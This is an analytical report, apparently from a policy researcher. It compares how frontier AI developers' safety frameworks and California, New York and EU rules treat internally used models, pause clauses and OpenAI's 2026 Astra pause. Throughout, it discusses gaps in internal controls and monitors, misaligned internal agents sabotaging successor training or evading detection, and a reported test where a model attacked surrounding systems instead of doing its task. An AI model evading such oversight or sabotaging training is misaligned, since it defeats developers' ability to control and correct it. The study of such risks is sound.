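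Under Meta's February 2025 framework, if a model seemed to uniquely enable a threat scenario, the company would pause development while it investigated whether other barriers still prevented a catastrophe. If they did, Meta would add the new scenarios to its framework and reassess the model, so a pause could end without any new safeguard. If they didn't, development would stop until Meta had identified adequate mitigations.

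Two conditions in the clause weaken it for internal models. The risk had to be one that Meta couldn't mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". If Meta proposed to use the model only internally, it could argue that limiting access was enough mitigation and continue development. The model also had to "uniquely" enable the risk, which it might not do if a rival's model were equally capable. Meta also defined catastrophic outcomes only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, so a model's skill at AI research would not by itself have stopped development.

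Magic, which develops coding models, chose a trigger that is much easier to check. If a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run, Magic had to have a full set of tests for dangerous abilities ready before substantial further development, or halt. The clause applies when Magic doesn't yet know whether its models are dangerous, and it prevents the company from training ever stronger models while it postpones the tests. Magic's text is less firm about what happens once the tests find a dangerous ability, and mentions a pause only as the worst case.

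G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, must pause work on capabilities if it can't reach the required level of security. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't say when that would be.

### What replaced Anthropic's pause

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that commitment. Anthropic explains in the current version that the old policy required acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The old policy did have an exception for reckless competitors, but Anthropic's new commitments depend on competitors from the start:

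| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed |
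| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" if it has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at AI research would not trigger either mandatory delay.

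Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all within months of automating AI research. Two of the rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe, and the third can't. Anthropic's framework doesn't require it to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This situation is plausible and may be the most dangerous one. Anthropic would answer that pausing alone also achieves least here, since the careless rival would continue.

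Starting a delay also requires stronger evidence than ending one. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of its lead before the first commitment applies, but the delay can end as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. A rumour about a competitor's unreleased model might therefore be enough to end a delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

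Anthropic promises to delay "AI development and deployment" without specifying public or internal deployment, so the promise seems to cover both. In that respect, it is broader than OpenAI's order to halt "further development".

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also stated that it may refrain from training or deploying models in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. In the changelog, Anthropic describes this as mostly a clarification. The statement doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, but the company can't later argue that its policy left no room for a pause.

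### Relaxing the rules when rivals do

Anthropic's commitments determine when it must slow down, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it lower safeguards it would otherwise need. The clause is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards, meet the three conditions described in the first section, and share information to support its claim that its own safeguards remain stronger. The halt at Critical appears in the framework's column of safeguard guidelines, so OpenAI could arguably use the clause to relax the halt too.

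There is a reasonable case for a clause like this. If anyone can already download a model that gives expert help with cyberattacks, strict filters on a second model inconvenience its users and protect few people. A developer that can't adjust its framework may also abandon it when a competitor ignores the rules, and a public, limited exception is better than that. Anthropic hopes that commitments tied to competitors' behaviour can help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if developers show one another what they are doing.

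OpenAI's conditions would also prevent two companies that both followed them from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the competitor it cites. But a third company that follows no such rule could still set a very low standard, and every other developer could then lower its own to just above that.

The case is much weaker for internal models. The public can see when a competitor releases a model, but usually not how it monitors its own agents, so a developer would struggle to confirm that the competitor's internal safeguards were worse.

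The risks also add up differently. If a public model already helps people build weapons, a second one may add little, because the same people can use the first. But a misaligned model inside one company adds to the danger from a misaligned model inside another. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 1 percent chance a year of an internal model causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is 1.99 percent, so the second company nearly doubles the total. OpenAI may adjust only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, a condition it should very rarely be able to meet for misalignment during internal use.

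### The August 2026 pause

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's halt clause. OpenAI slowed the model for two reasons, only one of which related to the clause, though *Axios' OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks (2026)* suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The first was the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. The framework doesn't require a halt after an incident. The nearest provision is a promise to review safeguards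 if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working. OpenAI went beyond pausing training and stopped running models, which its halt clause doesn't clearly require even at Critical.

The second reason was that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra itself had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 text required |
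|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | A review of safeguards that might not be working |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and monitored all agentic use of the model | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold | The same safeguards, and a halt if Astra already counted as Critical |
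| 28 August | Restarted a large frontier run | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| 1 September | Confirmed Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt until a Critical standard exists, and sufficient safeguards before deployment |

A good deal of work continued throughout. OpenAI kept running smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to check its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment before the largest run. Some Astra training already met the new security requirements. Of the work that didn't, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to secure systems first. It was still holding back some small experimental runs when it restarted the large one.

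According to OpenAI, the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. Stopping them delayed those versions, but the existing model remained available for testing and for work that met the new controls, and OpenAI was preparing it for release.

Whether OpenAI complied with its clause depends on when Astra "reached" Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework's wording is "halt". If the halt applied only after a formal finding that Astra was Critical, it began on 1 September, when OpenAI already considered its safeguards good enough for release, so the clause might never have stopped any work on Astra.

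OpenAI's practice supports an earlier date. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Under that approach, the halt would have begun by 7 August, and any further Astra training would have been a breach unless OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. OpenAI had new security requirements on 7 August and allowed work that met them. But on 18 August it was still describing stronger requirements that it had defined and begun to implement over the preceding weeks. Its conduct fits the clause's purpose fairly well but fits the literal wording less well.

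On 1 September, OpenAI set out two aims for safeguards at the Critical level. They must robustly stop malicious users from carrying out the most serious cyberattacks, and rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. The second aim explicitly covers internal development. These aims are much less specific than the framework's examples for High, which list possible safeguards and ways to test them. The clause requires OpenAI to specify a standard but doesn't require it to publish that standard, so outsiders can't tell whether a fuller version exists. OpenAI also broke no promise by leaving the framework unchanged, because in 2025 it had said only that it expected to update the framework before reaching Critical.

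OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from its other internal networks, so that escaping would take more than one breach. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests where the models could attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, Sol did so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

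OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, so Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine" is too high. If monitored models use 30 percent of a company's chips, monitoring them needs about another 6 percent. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements, but gave no figure.

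The beta would probably have required OpenAI to act sooner. It required mitigations to be ready by the time a model reached critical, and OpenAI's example assumed six months' warning. OpenAI learned of the problem with Astra from evaluations run over a few days on a model it had already built. But Astra might not have reached critical under the beta. One of the beta's two cyber tests required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it described Astra as meeting that version of the test. The other test, carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone, stayed the same.

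If OpenAI turns its September proposal on safety documentation into a rule, a training run might have to stop for lack of evidence even when the model is well below the Critical threshold. Staff could still keep using the last checkpoint saved before the run stopped.

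## Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers: partial coverage and silence

Most other developers' frameworks would also not stop staff from using such a checkpoint. METR's December 2025 list includes nine companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Of the four largest (Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon), only Meta now defines "deployment" to clearly include use by employees.

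Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026 and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* from June 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with a later OpenAI document, came out in February 2026. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* came out a year earlier and appears to still be current. The rows for the five smaller developers come from METR's comparison, which has no category for internal use, so a dash marks the questions it doesn't cover.

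| Developer and date | Does "deployment" include internal use? | Research-automation threshold? | Safeguard before staff use? | Misalignment during internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | In cybersecurity, a wait until testing ends; otherwise unclear | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not defined | No | Risk must be acceptable before "use", but no specific safeguard | Loss of control, without mention of internal use |
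| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not defined | Yes | Security only | Loss of control, with no threshold yet |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Apparently not | Yes | Security only | No |
| Magic, as of December 2025 | – | Yes, illustrative | – | Self-replication, in general |
| Naver, as of December 2025 | – | No | – | Loss of control, in general |
| G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, as of December 2025 | – | No | – | Not among the risks covered |

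Amazon's framework leaves out internal use by tying its safeguards to public release, so a model used only inside the company doesn't trigger them. Readers can at least see this limit.

xAI applies its process "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which sounds much broader. But it qualifies this with "as appropriate" and doesn't specify anything that staff must finish before employees get access. An outsider would struggle to name an event that breached it.

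G42 has thresholds only for biological and cyber threats. Even if it redefined deployment to include use by employees, it still wouldn't test whether a model could sabotage its successor. This gap is the hardest to close because G42 would need new tests and thresholds, whereas Amazon could extend its safeguards to staff by changing a few words.

### Meta's definition and its exceptions

Meta's glossary lists five types of deployment, ranging from internal deployment, for models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", to open release, in which anyone can download the weights. The glossary's definition is probably the clearest in any of the frameworks. But Meta says some of its requirements don't apply to every type, so whether a safeguard covers internal deployment depends on the risk.

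The strongest rule is in cybersecurity. Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model scores at least 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High for the planned deployment, and "such deployment will not be implemented" until Meta finishes harder tests. The same section covers testing for internal deployment, so the delay seems to apply there too.

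The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a high score is easy to reach. A model that solves an exercise only 13 percent of the time scores about 75 percent, because its chance of failing all ten attempts is about 25 percent (0.87 to the tenth power).

Heron is the hypothetical model from earlier sections. If its developer followed this rule, a score at that level would delay company-wide access in March until the harder tests were done. The three main developers' frameworks don't clearly require this delay.

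Meta's testing for internal use is less thorough, however. It assesses the "base model", and adds tools and supporting software only for its products and for outside developers. Employees would presumably have such tools too, which might let a model pass an exercise it would fail alone. Elsewhere, Meta promises to give models good tools when it tests them as agents, so it may do more than this passage requires.

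If the harder tests confirm a High rating, Meta needs safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate before it goes ahead. It tests safeguards against the attackers it expects in a particular deployment. Its examples of attackers include people who use a model through an interface and people who can retrain it, but not a malicious employee or the model itself.

Meta's specific rule on chemical and biological weapons covers only external deployment. It gives an illustrative minimum of 80 percent safe responses on one test, and 40 percent when testers try to get around the refusals. It doesn't clearly require the same refusals when staff use the model. But harm through "internal usage" can count toward a Critical rating in this area, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards during development.

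### Loss of control at Meta

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. The term means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta expects outsiders to cause most of the harm from weapons and hacking, but it thinks loss of control may be about as likely in one type of deployment as another, "including internal deployment".

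In one of Meta's scenarios, automated research produces new abilities faster than staff can evaluate them. A model reaches an initial checkpoint if it can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta then tests whether the model can do the research typically done by a senior engineer improving AI at the company, or whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

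Google uses the same phrase, but Meta suggests how to measure it. Meta thinks a reasonable sign would be a model that saturates at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of their release. It gives four example fields, so testing all of them would take at least eight benchmarks.

Outsiders could check this, unlike Google's version. But the result would depend on how hard the benchmarks are. If people responded to faster progress by writing much harder ones, models might take as long as before to saturate them, and Meta could miss the acceleration.

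If a model does well in these tests, Meta analyses it further, including through safety cases, to decide whether it is High or Critical. Meta's general rule would then require safeguards before deployment, apparently including internal deployment, but it hasn't specified which safeguards. It says its near-term work will focus on areas such as better detection of dangerous behaviour and preparing safety cases in advance. It also expects to need systems that analyse how staff use its internal models, but doesn't promise to have them running before staff get access.

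Meta gives two illustrative limits on a model's behaviour. The model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. If the second score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half the cases and still pass. Either limit would offer little reassurance about an agent with access to the company's training code.

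### The rule Meta dropped

Meta's first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, had no section on internal deployment, but it did limit access to a core research team when a model was rated High risk. Most employees therefore couldn't use such a model, however Meta defined deployment.

The 2026 version instead calls for "heightened access controls to model weights". Most staff can use a model without handling its weights, so thousands of employees could use a High model under this wording. Meta's change log lists the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but not the removal of the limit on who could use the model.

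Meta still acknowledges that, at the Critical level, strict limits on weight access are "functionally incompatible" with active development, because a broader team has to work with the model. In 2025 it would have stopped development at that point, but now it can continue if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

The new version covers more models. Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta (2026) called the update "more rigorous", which is fair for the range of risks and models it covers. But the old rule for High models inside the company was stricter, and it was easier to check because anyone with the access list could count the names on it.

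Meta also promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and to give "relevant authorities" a summary when appropriate. When it releases a frontier model, it publishes a preparedness report that includes evidence from any earlier internal use. For Heron, the public would see that evidence around June. Meta wouldn't have to publish a report on a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use but customers never will.

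### xAI's promise about "use"

xAI's framework started from almost nothing. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered no model that employees could have been using. By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered the company's models in general, but described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

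Both versions, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025), deal with the "development, deployment, and release" of models. Naming deployment and release separately suggests that a model can be deployed before its release. The June 2026 version repeats the phrase but doesn't define "deployment" or "release."

In June, xAI also promised to proceed with a model's development, sale or "use" only if the company finds the risks acceptable. Since sale is listed separately, "use" could well include use by xAI's own staff. On that reading, someone would have to accept Heron's risks before March.

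But xAI also writes that its evaluations come before "wider deployment" and are a precondition for public release. This leaves room for a narrower deployment first, perhaps to fifty researchers or to the whole company. xAI says it "may" run smaller evaluations if a model's "integrations into xAI's systems" materially increase risk, as Heron's access to production code would, but it does not commit to running them.

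xAI's list of major risks includes loss of control but not automated research. It trains models against deception and tests agents in sandboxes. It calls exact scenarios "speculative" and points out that many of them require a model to be good at hacking, which it already tracks as a misuse risk.

That reasoning works better for a model trying to escape than for one used inside the company, because the latter could sabotage its successor's training code without hacking anything.

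xAI's current framework is also harder to check than its predecessor. In December 2025, METR noted that xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Six months later, the framework referred to benchmarks and risk tiers without naming a benchmark or giving a required score. Its basic protection against malicious use is to train "publicly deployed" models to refuse, which does not cover models that only employees use.

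### Microsoft's tests and safeguards

Microsoft tests its most advanced models during and after the first stage of training, after later training, and before deployment. It repeats an initial screening at least every six months. Microsoft would therefore probably screen a model like Heron before staff used it widely, even if the company did not plan to sell it.

Microsoft must apply safety measures "prior to deployment" if a model reaches High or Critical, but its framework doesn't define deployment. Its examples of these measures are refusing harmful requests, giving guidance to people who build products with the model, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model in phases. These mostly protect against misuse by customers or help them use the model safely.

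Microsoft has had a category for advanced autonomy, including AI research, since its first version in February 2025. The current levels are:

| Level | What the model can do alone |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks of a few hours, with human help when something complex goes wrong |
| High | Several days of general work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level |
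| Critical | The whole AI research process, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

After applying safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again to make sure its capabilities rate no higher than Medium. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that reliably refuses to help is less useful to an attacker. It makes much less sense for autonomy, because monitoring an agent that can work alone for days doesn't reduce that ability to a few hours. To lower the rating, Microsoft would have to make the agent less capable.

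If "deployment" included internal use, Microsoft's framework, read literally, would bar its engineers from using any agent that codes as well as an expert. Microsoft probably didn't intend that, which suggests the word means release. But Microsoft can also consider safeguards around the model in its overall risk assessment, so it may not apply the ratings so literally.

Microsoft's clearest rule about staff concerns security. One example it gives of what it requires for a High model is limiting weight access to core research, safety and security teams. Like Meta's old rule, this restricts who can handle the weights but not who can use the model. For Critical models, Microsoft expects to need specially protected workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

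Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in February 2026, defining it as a model undermining human control "when deployed". It is still researching how to test for this risk before deployment and has set no levels for it, so there is currently no loss-of-control threshold for a misaligned internal agent to cross.

### Amazon's threshold for release

Amazon has a threshold for a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. This ability is close to the one in Anthropic's current threshold, but Amazon's reason for including it is different. Amazon worries that automated research could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, and it describes all its thresholds as abilities that could harm the public "if misused".

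Under Amazon's framework, a model that crosses the threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without appropriate safeguards. Some sentences use only "deploy", but the safety measures are meant to stop people from eliciting the dangerous capability after deployment, and the governance section again refers to models being "publicly released". Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) evaluated Amazon's Nova Premier model for automated research, weapons and cyber risks to see whether it exceeded "release thresholds".

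Under this rule, Amazon could use an automated researcher internally for months before any safety measure was due. Most of the measures listed, such as filtering harmful requests and resisting malicious fine-tuning by customers, wouldn't stop the automated researcher from sabotaging its successor.

Amazon's security rules do apply before release. Staff must belong to the right permission group and have a hardware security token to work with model systems or data. Amazon also runs background checks on employees and looks for unusual patterns in their access to sensitive material. Like other developers' security rules, these work better against thieves than against a misaligned agent running with an engineer's permissions.

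Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. Its October 2025 entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* still referred readers to the same thresholds and to safeguards "before deploying".

### Smaller developers

METR's comparison mainly shows which risks the smaller developers cover. In December 2025, Magic was the only one of the five that listed automated AI research as a risk. Microsoft, Amazon and now Meta also list it, so four of the nine developers outside the main three do.

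Magic makes coding models, so it has an obvious reason to think about this risk. But it described its capability levels as illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before "deploying frontier coding models", and a coding model can be very useful to the company that built it well before the company deploys it.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, lists loss of control as a risk in its safety framework, but METR found no capability thresholds or measures to secure model weights in that framework. Without a threshold, no test result would oblige Naver to act.

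G42, Cohere and NVIDIA left out both automated research and loss of control. G42 covered biological and cyber threats. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focused on those customers and on problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's autonomy, so an internal agent could in principle get a higher rating, but METR found no capability threshold in NVIDIA's framework either.

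METR noted in March 2025 that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but it didn't count them among the twelve. METR's December list included no Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's survey included Z.ai, but survey answers don't bind a company.

### Whether the innocent explanations still hold

A company may have said little about internal use because it had no frontier model. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, had said Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier". DeSantis hoped to close the gap within a year.

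That explanation may not last. In July, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova range to concentrate on a single frontier model due that autumn. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) warned customers not to plan around the unconfirmed release. Amazon also has a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). If Amazon catches up, its staff will probably have a frontier model before its customers do, and its framework's main safeguards will not apply until customers get access.

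Being behind the frontier also does little to prevent sabotage, because the risk depends largely on what a model can access. A mediocre agent that can edit training data could still damage the next model.

Models can also influence one another in more ordinary ways. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova Premier as a teacher for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A hidden flaw in the teacher might pass to the smaller models even when everyone uses the teacher as intended.

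Publishing open weights gives developers another reason to concentrate on release. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so release is the last chance to prevent misuse, and employees have no special access once everyone has the model. Neither reason justifies overlooking the months before release, when only the company has the model. Meta has published open models for years and now has the most explicit definition of internal deployment, so a tradition of openness doesn't prevent a developer from writing one.

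Some companies also sell access to other firms' models, and might reasonably leave the most serious risks to the firms that trained them. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), Amazon's customers can now run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres. This explanation is getting weaker for Microsoft. eWeek reported that the company was replacing outside models with its own technology to cut costs and rely less on partners.

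Reselling also creates a gap when the seller's own engineers use the outside model. Microsoft runs its initial screening on another company's model only after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Amazon's framework covers only frontier models "developed by Amazon". If Amazon's engineers had Claude repair their training code overnight, they would be customers under Anthropic's framework, and Amazon's framework would not cover the model.

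## How California, New York and EU rules changed the texts

In February 2025, when Amazon published a framework that left out internal use, no US law required developers to publish a framework. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to address internal use in writing. New York has passed a very similar law, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. All three cover models that only the developer uses, but they mostly let developers choose their own safeguards.

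### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that had over $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law can therefore apply to a company before it releases anything.

Such a company must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how the company approaches ten subjects. In the text of the law, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), three of the ten directly concern models inside the company:

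- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and mentions internal use separately, which avoids the usual confusion about "deployment". The drawback is that duties tied to deployment don't apply until release. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, would not have to publish a transparency report until June, and would never have to if it kept the model internal.

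*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that "extensively" has no definition. A company could decide that having fifty researchers run Heron day and night does not count as extensive use.

The law's definition of catastrophe also fits some internal dangers better than others. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that broke out during training and attacked a power grid would clearly qualify. If Heron quietly weakened its successor's safety training and the successor caused a disaster a year later, lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident. The law doesn't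 mention automated AI research, so a framework could probably comply without a research-automation threshold.

SB 53 also does not set a standard for any of the ten subjects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the bill became law, that developers only had to describe "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

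Separately from the framework, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If Heron's developer sends a summary on 1 March and opens Heron to all staff on 2 March, the state may not learn about the risks of that wider use until June, the month customers get access.

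The public won't see the summary. An earlier draft of the bill would have required more disclosure. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), written in August, lists a section of the bill called "Internal use assessment publication". By September, lawmakers had replaced publication with confidential summaries, one of several changes that the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic therefore tells the public more about internal models in its voluntary Risk Reports than California requires.

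### What New York adds

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects as California's law, almost word for word. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

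The difference could matter for internal use. One sentence about reviewing risks before extensive internal use describes an approach, but a New York official could reasonably object that it contains no detail. New York's regulator must also agree to any schedule for summaries other than every three months.

The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. If staff in a Manhattan office used Heron in March, that would probably count as operating it there, even if the company never released it.

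### The EU code before a model reaches the market

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model's development, release or "use" only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. California's law requires Heron's developer to describe how it decides on extensive internal use, while the code requires it to decide before March, using criteria it sets itself, that the risks are acceptable.

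The code also calls for light tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses, for example based on how many people have access to the model or what tools it has. Security measures must stay in place until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, unless people can already download a more capable model. The measures must cover insider threats, which IAPS notes include models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

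The main report to the EU's AI Office, however, is due only when a company puts a model on the market. It must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The office would get a useful account of how the company used Heron internally in the spring, but only around June. If the company never put Heron on the market, it wouldn't have to write the report.

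| Heron | California, and New York from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| January: training | The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights | Light tests at chosen points, and security against theft |
| March: company-wide use | The developer follows whatever review its framework describes | Use goes ahead only if the developer finds the risks acceptable |
| March to June | Confidential summary of any internal-use assessment, normally every three months | No regular report |
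| June: release | Public transparency report | Full assessment first, then a report to the AI Office |

Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is unclear how far the act applies to purely internal models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The act covers companies that put AI systems "into service", which can include a company's own use. But it exempts systems and models made only for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper consider the research exemption narrow. Heron writes production code for its developer, so the company would struggle to argue that it built the model only for research.

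### OpenAI's two documents, line by line

OpenAI's legal text, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers both the Californian and the European rules. It overlaps with the voluntary Preparedness Framework but treats internal use quite differently:

| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal models are in scope? | For example, agents used only internally that substantially advance the frontier | Models covered "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
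| What comes before staff use? | Automated tests, for a significant new agent | Tests "before deployment", which may or may not include internal deployment |
| Who approves it? | Leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's review | A model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| What if the model is misaligned? | Protection for large-scale internal deployment at High in cybersecurity | Three levels of loss of control, with no specific safeguard for any of them |
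| What if staff misuse it? | At Critical, safeguards must withstand malicious insiders | Screening, training and monitoring of personnel |
| Who can reach unreleased weights? | At High, staff whose jobs require it, with logs and regular reviews | Authorised personnel, with encryption, approval by several people and logs |
| When must development halt? | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No halt clause |

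The voluntary text is more specific about what OpenAI must do. It can also cover more models, because the legal text applies only to models above compute thresholds. A small model that excels at AI research could fall below those thresholds and still do important work inside the company.

The legal text better describes what a dangerous internal model might be able to do. At its second level of loss of control, a model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. One example is inserting software flaws that expert reviewers miss. At the third level, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading control. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable threshold for deception. But OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except for self-improvement risks, and a reader can't tell what would change inside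 the company when a model moved from one level to the next.

OpenAI may have written rules for internal models elsewhere. The EU code requires signatories to describe the safeguards for each level of risk, and the AI Office receives the full framework. For EU purposes, the public document is only a summary, so the full version could contain such rules, which only the company and the office can read. For California, though, OpenAI says the public document is its framework.

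The first row of the table shows the most important case of a framework covering less than the law. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's scope sentence applies to internal models only for that included risk, and then only in some cases. Suppose an employee used Heron to design a pathogen. This would clearly be a risk from internal use under SB 53, but it seems to fall outside OpenAI's sentence. OpenAI could reply that its definition of systemic risk mentions "use" and that its security section covers insiders. But a reader has to combine several passages to reach that answer, and OpenAI doesn't say in any of them how it would stop the employee.

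### Which text the state can enforce

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework. The clearest case against OpenAI would involve a broken promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, because the company has named that document as the one the law requires.

The state's ability to enforce the Preparedness Framework is less certain. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, which describes both documents. OpenAI also writes that the two together describe its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of how it makes deployment decisions. The attorney general could argue that both count, though OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has specified which document that is.

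The answer would matter for the Preparedness Framework's clause on misalignment at High capability in cybersecurity. If OpenAI ignored that clause, it would be hard to find a sentence in the legal text that it had also violated.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether in either document or in a blog post. If OpenAI had known in November 2026 that it wasn't monitoring all internal use involving tools, its claim to be doing so could have been a violation. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also wouldn't stop OpenAI from ending the monitoring in January, since the November statement would have been true when made.

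The promises in the legal text that are easiest to enforce concern security. OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default, and limits the rate at which authorised staff can access unreleased models. An inspector could check both, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to cover internal models "in some cases".

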